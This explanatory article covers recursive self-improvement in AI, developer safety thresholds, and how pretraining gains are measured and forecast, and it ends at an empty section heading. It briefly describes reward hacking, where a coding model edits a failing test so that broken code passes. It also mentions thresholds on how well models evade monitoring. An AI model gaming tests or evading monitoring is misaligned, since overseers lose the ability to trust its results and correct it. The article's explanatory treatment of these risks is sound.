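# Pretraining research and self-improving AI systems: what the term means and how close current methods are

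## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and trains a more capable successor, which then does the same, with little or no human work. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical concern in the 2020s, when language models began to write much of the code that AI companies use to build the next models. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that write most about RSI, both say they have not reached it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote "We are not there yet" in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Three months later, OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, wrote in a blog post that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

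Many people also use "recursive self-improvement" in much weaker senses, the weakest of which covers any help an AI system gives to the people who train the next one. Knowing what work goes into building a model helps to tell these senses apart.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Developers build it in roughly five stages, though the stages overlap and teams often return to earlier ones.

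To pretrain a model, engineers first gather an enormous body of text and code, mostly from the web. They then remove duplicates and junk and decide how much of each kind of material to keep. AI systems can write the filtering code, score pages for quality, and write new training text, called synthetic data.

Pretraining comes next and usually takes the most computation. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers (its weights), and for each position in the text it gives a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, the average error on text that they kept out of training. For a text of *N* tokens,

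*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all tokens before it).

A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss *L*, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers measure the computation used to train it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, researchers call this a compute-efficiency gain of 2, and finding such gains is a large part of pretraining research. An AI system can propose a change to the training recipe, test it on a small model and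 write faster code for the chips. It can also keep the training systems running. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, given little more than access to the computing cluster, traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. The company estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The scores come from a verifier, which is anything that decides whether an output or a change is good, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a numerical score or another model. AI systems can take over work in this stage by writing the tasks and grading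 the attempts. Reward hacking, where a model raises its measured score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure, also usually happens in this stage. The standard example is a coding model that edits a failing test until its broken program passes.

The next stage is evaluation, in which developers run benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and check for dangerous abilities before release. Two measures are important for tracking progress over time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. AI systems can write test problems, run them and grade the results.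 Handing this stage over to them carries a particular risk, because people rely on these results to decide whether the other stages went well.

In deployment, the developer puts the model to work, usually inside a harness, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent. An agent works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and acting again. A research agent plans experiments, codes and runs them, and reads the results. An agent can rewrite parts of its own harness, so improvement can continue after training stops. The developer's own staff also use the deployed model, so this year's model does some of the work on next year's.

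Anthropic divides the work in all five stages into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Anthropic says Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but falls well short of them in choosing goals. The work left to humans is called research judgement, or taste, and involves deciding which questions to pursue, which results to trust and when to stop.

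Uplift and acceleration are easy to confuse. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is an increase in how fast the models themselves improve. A lab can have a lot of uplift and hardly any acceleration, for instance if its engineers write code three times as fast but still have to wait for time on the same number of chips.

### From Good's argument to current usage

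The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good inferred that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. A fuller version of that last claim, in a later book excerpted on Bookmate, adds that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

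Good's definition guarantees a machine that designs better than any human, but not one that can design something better than itself. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the next easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Good treated design as a purely intellectual activity, but much of today's model building is experiment, which needs chips and time however clever the experimenter is. In another respect, Good's definition is stricter than the argument requires, because a system that surpassed people only at AI research could still start the process, even if it was bad at poetry and law.

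Good thought that designing the machine he had in mind would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning. Pretraining on internet text is a different approach. But he also thought that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation while people had more imagination, which is close to how Anthropic now divides the work between Claude and its researchers.

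Later theorists described how a system might improve itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the most to spread the phrase "recursive self-improvement", imagined a "seed AI" that understands and rewrites its own source code, then uses its improved intelligence to find the next rewrite. He later asked whether a system that uses its added intelligence to make itself more intelligent would gain more or less from each round than from the one before. People still study this question with the economic models they apply to AI laboratories. The idea of a program editing its own source code fits modern systems less well, because a language model's abilities lie mostly in weights that no one wrote by hand. To improve itself, such a system generally has to train a better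 version.

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company puts this at the end of a sequence that began in 2021, when people wrote all the code. Chatbots then supplied snippets, coding agents wrote whole files, and today's agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic calls the final stage "closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?".

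OpenAI has used the term in two ways. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out which capabilities the company tracks as dangerous, describes a recursively self-improving model as one capable of "fully automated AI R&D". This is close to Anthropic's meaning, except that OpenAI describes the work AI takes over, while Anthropic describes what AI produces. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for international safety standards uses the term more broadly. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, RSI there means a process in which AI systems take on a growing share of developing later generations, potentially speeding up progress. On that description, RSI has already begun and only the "fully autonomous" version lies ahead, so a claim that RSI is under way and a claim that it is not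 happening today may both be consistent with OpenAI's usage.

Willison (2026), in *3 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”*, defines the term even more loosely, as "when AI systems help train their successors". This is only a label for a topic page on the programmer Simon Willison's widely read weblog, but it captures a common usage. It also covers much ordinary practice, including any use of one model to grade the next model's training answers. Some of the scepticism about the term is an objection to this loose usage. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl on a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks that more code written by AI shows a helpful technology and no great leap. Giansiracusa's point counts against treating the share of AI-written code as proof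 that recursive self-improvement is approaching. It has less force against Anthropic's stated definition, which the company says it has not met.

Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, uses the term more strictly, distinguishing it from iteration and self-improvement. In iteration, an agent fixes an output and starts the next task unchanged. In self-improvement, the agent makes a lasting change to itself, such as a new tool or a recorded skill, but is still judged by the same test. Recursion requires the system to make the test harder as well, without making it possible to cheat. Schmid concludes that no public system does this. The requirement addresses a real limit, since a fixed test cannot measure further improvement once a system passes it. But it seems too strong as a definition. If a model trained a better model, and that one trained a better one again, most people would call the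 result recursive self-improvement even if humans had written every test.

### What improves, and who checks

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), the most systematic survey of the topic, classifies 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes.

One axis is what the system improves. It can be the system's behaviour in deployment, as when a model revises an answer or an agent edits its harness (393 papers). It can be the policy, the model's learned way of responding, which changes through training on data or rewards the model generated (340). It can be the evaluator, the mechanism that defines "better" for everything else (318). Or it can be the research process, where AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and discover algorithms (139). The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. Chen and colleagues use "evaluator" for what the field often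 calls a verifier. They reserve "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as proof checkers, and use "judge" for those without one, such as a language model asked for its opinion.

The other axis is how far the loop is closed, which depends on who validates changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result drives the improvement, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

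Chen and colleagues' central distinction, which applies across both axes, is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement (RSI). Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and the criteria or mechanisms for improving it, with no external constraint. Four examples show how the scheme works.

| Example | What improves | Who validates the change | Kind |
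|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises its own answer | Behaviour in deployment | The model alone (closed loop), or a program check that people audit (human on the loop) | Bounded, if the check is external |
| A model trains on its own correct solutions | The trained policy | An answer checker, with people auditing the result (human on the loop) | Bounded |
| An agent tunes a training script | The research process | A fixed loss measurement, with people deciding what to adopt (human on the loop) | Bounded |
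| A model builds its successor | The research process, and through it the policy and perhaps the evaluator | The system itself (closed loop) | Open-ended, if the system also sets the tests |

Answer revision shows that a closed loop is not alarming in itself. A chatbot that rereads and changes its draft unprompted has closed the loop completely, but any gain disappears when the conversation ends, and often there is none. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Researchers responded by adding external checks, which made these methods more reliable but less autonomous.

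When a model is trained on its own solutions, the improvement persists in its weights. Usually, the model samples many attempts at a problem, a checker keeps those that reach the right answer, the developers fine-tune the model on them, and the cycle repeats. The quality of the improvement depends on the checker, which can accept a lucky guess based on faulty reasoning.

An agent that finds a better learning rate for a training script improves the model that the script trains, but the agent itself does not change. The step becomes recursive only if the new model later takes over the agent's job and does it better. Schmid notes the same gap in a report of an agent that edited its own harness and scored higher on a benchmark. The report did not show that the edited agent had become better at finding its next edit.

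A model that builds its successor would span several cells of the grid, because it would choose data, train a policy, design tests and run the research as parts of one project. Chen and colleagues concede that their grid records where each improvement occurs but not whether several improvements belong to a single developing system. They also take the objective as given, so the grid does not cover whether the system is pursuing the right goal. The grid is therefore better for ruling out recursive self-improvement than for identifying it.

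On this evidence, almost everything published falls short of recursive self-improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded refinement with a human on the loop, and the closed-loop row has few papers in any column. These counts are uncertain because a single annotator classified the papers, with help from keyword rules. The corpus is also only a sample, 74% of it from 2026, and roughly 54 of the 379 papers from a supplementary search are off topic. The larger problem is that the most advanced work goes on inside companies and outsiders can see only what those companies publish, so an empty cell in the academic literature is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic isn't doing that kind of work.

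### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have their own reasons to decide in advance what would count as recursive self-improvement. Several publish safety frameworks that name a level of capability and the precautions the company will take when it reaches that level.

OpenAI sets two levels for AI self-improvement in its April 2025 text. A model reaches "High" if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' situation in 2024. To show this uplift, OpenAI would have to compare what its researchers get done with the model against what they got done in 2024, and judge whether the difference is about what a capable human assistant would add. Controlled trials or careful staff surveys could provide evidence of this, but a benchmark score could do so only indirectly. A model can meet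 the threshold even if models are not improving any faster. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at this level.

OpenAI considers a model capable of recursive self-improvement at the level it calls "Critical", which a model reaches by meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks for a generation in 2024. Several months at that faster pace would produce at least three generations in a row, so OpenAI could confirm the lagging indicator only when the acceleration was well under way. It would also have to show that the model caused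 the speed-up, rather than something else such as a large delivery of new chips. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Much therefore depends on the leading indicator, which is the vaguer of the two. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum site GreaterWrong, argues that if "superhuman" means something different from the narrow superhuman performance that already exists, OpenAI should state the criterion. The objection seems right. In one essay, Anthropic already calls Claude superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment, but also reports large gaps in its choice of goals. Whether such a system is a superhuman research scientist depends on which of these abilities the threshold refers to. The GreaterWrong essay also complains that self-improvement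 was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in the system card (the safety documentation) for GPT-5.5, which leaves OpenAI to interpret its own wording.

The wording may change soon. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework after a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's announcement about its newest model, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It places self-improvement under "loss of control" and grades models by how they compare with human experts on complex projects and how well they can evade monitoring, but it doesn't include a test of research speed.

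Anthropic defines its threshold by the speed of AI progress. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic's change log acknowledges that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. The productivity test would be much easier to meet, because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would normally less than double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, of April 2026, and said that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, so the phrase quoted from version 3 indicates roughly where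 the threshold lies and should not be read as the current text.

On the capability reading, AI would cross Anthropic's bar if it doubled the average yearly rate of improvement from 2018 to 2024, measured on some agreed scale. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI also uses 2024 as its baseline, and progress that year was faster than the 2018–2024 average, so the gap between the two bars is probably wider than the multiples suggest.

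The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reached the first if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Evidence for the first would come from the pace of progress, as with Anthropic's threshold. For the second, the company would have to give the model a whole team's work and find that nobody needed to step in. The second level is demanding because "any team" includes the teams that decide what to work on.

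It makes sense to separate speed from autonomy, because either can occur without the other. A company whose researchers still chose every direction could double its rate of progress and meet a speed threshold, even though no system had designed its own successor. A system that built its successor unaided, but took as long as people do, would satisfy Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement without meeting any speed threshold. It is hard to tell whether any company has crossed a speed threshold, because research speed is hard to measure even from inside the company.

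In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI has since proposed measuring the model instead of the research. Developers would share a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity, which OpenAI calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The rule would apply however the model was developed, so no one would need to determine how much of the work an AI had done. It would also depend heavily on the link between predicting text well and being capable.

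## What pretraining research does and how its gains are measured

Pretraining researchers try to get a better base model out of a given amount of computation, which usually means a lower pretraining loss. They test changes to the training recipe on models far smaller than the one the company plans to build, then judge whether any gains would hold at full size. They often judge wrongly, and for related reasons, published estimates of how fast pretraining improves differ by more than a factor of ten.

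### What researchers change

Much of pretraining research goes into filtering and mixing the training text. The filters are often small models. A team trains a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model's performance and discards the rest.

Architecture is the layout of the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can relate each token directly to any earlier one. Transformers replaced LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Smaller changes include new ways of encoding each token's position in the text, and moving the normalisation steps that keep the network's internal values in a workable range. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the model can have many more weights without a proportional increase in computation.

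The optimizer is the rule that turns errors on a batch of text into changes to the weights. AdamW has been the usual choice for years. The learning rate sets how large those changes are. A schedule varies it over the run, typically raising it briefly at the start and then lowering it gradually until the end.

Researchers also lower numerical precision, storing each number in fewer bits so that chips process more per second, and rewrite software so that chips spend less time waiting for memory. These changes save time and money but leave the number of FLOP roughly the same, so a compute-efficiency gain does not include them. The omitted savings may be small. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. He used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record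 and found that savings other than FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. But the contest began with well-optimised code, and he estimates that the earlier savings, from 2019 to 2024, were a factor of very roughly 2.25. These ratios also don't reflect that the largest models would be impractical to train without such systems work.

### From small runs to a forecast

A company can't try each idea at full size. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one run of 10²⁷ FLOP would tie up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Researchers instead train a series of small models with the old recipe and another with the new one. They fit a curve to each series and compare the two curves at the size of the planned run. The usual curve is

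*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from its limited data. *A* and *B* scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from their own runs, and the values hold only for the training recipe and kind of text used in those runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

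The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the results by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and their own fit described those results much better. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, in conflict with the paper's own advice, while the corrected one gives about 20:

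*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The model's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530.

Suppose a new filter improves the text so much that each token is worth two of the old ones. The 20 billion tokens then count as 40 billion, the data term drops to 0.276, and the loss falls to 2.450. The better text also makes it worthwhile to shift some computation from data to model size. A model of 1.41 billion parameters trained on 14.1 billion filtered tokens uses the same 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reaches 2.447. On the old text, a loss of 2.447 would take 1.41 billion parameters and 28.3 billion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The filter's compute-efficiency gain is therefore 2, because the old text requires twice the computation. In practice, researchers start from the observed loss and use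 the old recipe's curve to find how much computation that recipe would have needed to reach it.

In this example, a gain of 2 lowers the loss by 0.083. At Chinchilla's training compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the same gain lowers the loss by only 0.018 under the same formula. Forecasts for large runs therefore have to be very accurate to be useful.

Scaling-law predictions are good, but not always good enough. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), again using the Chinchilla results, fitted a power law to the models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of the larger ones with an average error of 1.3%. That is about 0.03 on a loss of 2.1, which is only slightly less than the reduction in loss from doubling the computation for a model of 10 billion parameters.

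Delphi, a set of 88 models that the open-research group Marin Community trained on one recipe, is a harder test. Its largest run used 10²³ FLOP, 333 times as much as the largest of the 81 runs available for fitting. *Meta Models* (2026) reports the results in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Over the seven held-out runs, the Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, and a plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. The method that *Meta Models* proposes missed by 0.009 on average but by 0.032 on the largest run. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling the computation for that run would lower the loss by about 0.025 nats. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, and some of the error will cancel when researchers compare two recipes. Still, with forecast errors of this size, a team could easily miss a 20% gain or see one that isn't there.

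Other equations may be more accurate than the Chinchilla law. *Skaling* (2026) offers one whose error in predicting larger models was about a third as large on one collection of runs, but the improvement nearly disappeared for the most distant predictions in that collection.

Poor tuning can make the comparison unreliable before anyone fits a curve. Papers have claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, tuning each carefully. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse late in a run as the learning rate fell, so researchers who stopped early to save money could choose the worse one. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that with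 rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, although researchers "must extrapolate them with care".

Small runs also limit what researchers can measure. According to the model card for Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), accuracy on hard benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even as the probabilities the model gives to right answers improve smoothly. Loss is much more sensitive, but it depends on the text, so researchers can't use it to fairly compare models trained on different data.

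### How fast the gains have come

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered perplexity scores for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They fitted a version of the scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more each year. In that fit, the computation needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 3x a year and roughly 22,000x over the whole period.

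The method treats every developer as equally skilled at any given date, a weakness that its lead author, Anson Ho, has since conceded. If the developers with the most computation also had the best methods, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) replaced perplexity with a single capability score built from 38 benchmarks, the approach behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. It assumed that capability rises by *k* for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, was the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained on one recipe in several sizes. Frontier capability was also rising by 0.297 a year for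 reasons that computation did not explain. That yearly rise is equivalent to multiplying training computation by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

Small errors in *k* change the estimate greatly because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. The estimate is 4x a year for one Llama family and 20x for another, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Because that range includes 1x, which would mean no progress, the central estimate of 6x is only weak evidence that progress has doubled since the earlier study.

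Other estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, but it includes post-training and tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. It therefore measures how little computation a follower needs to match an existing capability. Part of the saving can come from training on a stronger model's output, and the usual count leaves out the computation used to build that stronger model. Ho's own guess, with post-training included, is about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

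All of these figures come from retrospective analysis of models that others had trained for their own purposes. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the research model OLMo-2, and one public body of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Every run used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Because the training texts differed, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

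At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0x and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7x. If the two multiply, the total is about 44x, or 1.9x a year. But Patel and Han also measured the combined change, from the 2019 recipe on 2019 data to the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and got 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. The combined measurement is better because it doesn't assume how the gains combine. Patel and Han say the gains are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But adding effects on benchmark scores is different from multiplying factors of computation, so this result doesn't guarantee that the factors multiply.

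| Estimate | Period | Models | Measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Published models of many sizes | Perplexity on fixed texts | About 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | Frontier models | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | About 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each level | Combined capability score | 16x to 60x |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | New runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.57x jointly, 1.9x if gains multiply |
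| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | GPT-2-sized models | Loss, with data held fixed | About 1.6x |

The choice of measure explains part of the spread. Choosing data that helps with mathematics or code does little to improve perplexity on old Wikipedia text but can greatly raise a benchmark average, which also includes any gains from post-training. The training data differ as well. Patel and Han used public web text and left out synthetic data and material bought from human experts, both of which commercial developers use. Scale also matters, because some improvements help only in large models or on long texts. Chinchilla's training run was about 59,000 times larger than Patel and Han's largest, and frontier runs are now much larger than Chinchilla's.

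### Data or models

Beren Millidge had argued a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data accounts for most of the measured gains. Those gains depend heavily on the test. In one of his examples, Llama 2, a 2023 model, probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3 does, but benchmarks don't cover them. Developers have moved the training text towards what people care about and test for, which looks like greater efficiency on those tests.

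Patel and Han's result supports him at small scale, but they warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making much larger runs possible without training becoming unstable or the chips running out of memory. Their experiment doesn't measure that contribution, because every run was small enough to avoid those problems anyway.

It is also unclear whether the data gains would hold up in large models. Patel and Han suggest that they might shrink, since junk text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb a good deal of it. A developer who filters hard may also run short of text and have to repeat it. But the benefit of having more text would grow with scale. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. By the 20-to-1 rule, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion, so the experiment barely tested the effect of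 having too little text. Chinchilla's training run would have gone through OpenWebText more than 150 times.

Gundlach thinks that how developers use data matters more than its quality. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with under 30 billion tokens of newer, filtered text, compared with the roughly 100 billion OpenAI had used. But OpenAI had probably trained on the same pages many times, and did not yet know how much data a model of that size needed. Gundlach suspects that quality, with the amount of data held fixed, was worth a factor of 2 to 4.

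### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000x gain over eleven years to particular inventions. They ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a model and measuring how much extra computation it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than 2x. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7x over an LSTM, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9x. Patel and Han found the same kind of shortfall.

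Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs with transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer's loss fell faster as computation grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a high loss, which a small run can achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The gap keeps widening because the new recipe's loss has a larger scaling exponent. Suppose the old recipe's loss exceeds the floor *E* by *a*/*C*^γ, and the new recipe's by *b*/*C*^δ. To match the new recipe at computation *C*, the old one needs an amount proportional to *C*^(δ/γ). Dividing by *C* gives the gain, which is proportional to *C*^(δ/γ − 1). If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If δ is a quarter larger than γ, the gain grows tenfold with every ten-thousandfold increase in computation, even with no further improvement to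 the recipe.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360x. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352x. Another 3.7x comes from replacing a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues, which put too much of a growing budget into model size, with Chinchilla's balance of data and model size. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Early and modern transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so most refinements since 2017 help small and large models about equally.

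On this account, much of what looks like steady discovery came from companies spending more on computation each year and getting larger gains from two old ideas. The measured gains therefore depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant at 2x.

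The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Large LSTMs haven't had the years of tuning that transformers have, and better tuning might narrow the gap. If the measured difference in exponents is off by 25% either way, the two changes still account for most of the gain, but the size of the total gain is much less certain. Epoch AI also objects that capabilities kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation, which better data might explain but scale dependence can't.

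Even if the 352x is far off, the finding is a problem for anyone doing research on small models. Ma's optimizers lost most of their advantage as the models grew, so a small test overstated their value, while a small test of the transformer would have understated its value. Some ideas might do worse than the old method at small sizes and better at large ones, and a team that tests at one small size would discard them. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The remedy is to test at several sizes and compare the slopes, but estimating a slope well requires a wide range of sizes, and the largest models in that range take a lot of compute to train.

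Access to computation therefore affects which ideas researchers can recognise and how much they gain from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training computation to exploit them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would raise capability little until more chips arrived.

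This limit may apply less to data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could have found by training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked best. Patel and Han's small models gained most from this kind of work, but nobody has yet repeated their experiment at the model sizes where companies would use the results.

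## Pretraining loss, post-training and capability in the developers' own figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. AI companies had kept such figures secret because competitors could use them to judge the quality of a company's data and methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that loss would remain informative after today's benchmarks had become useless, and he proposed that developers agree on limits based on it. Within two weeks, Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve and warned that loss leaves out much of what makes recent models capable.

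### OpenAI's loss curve

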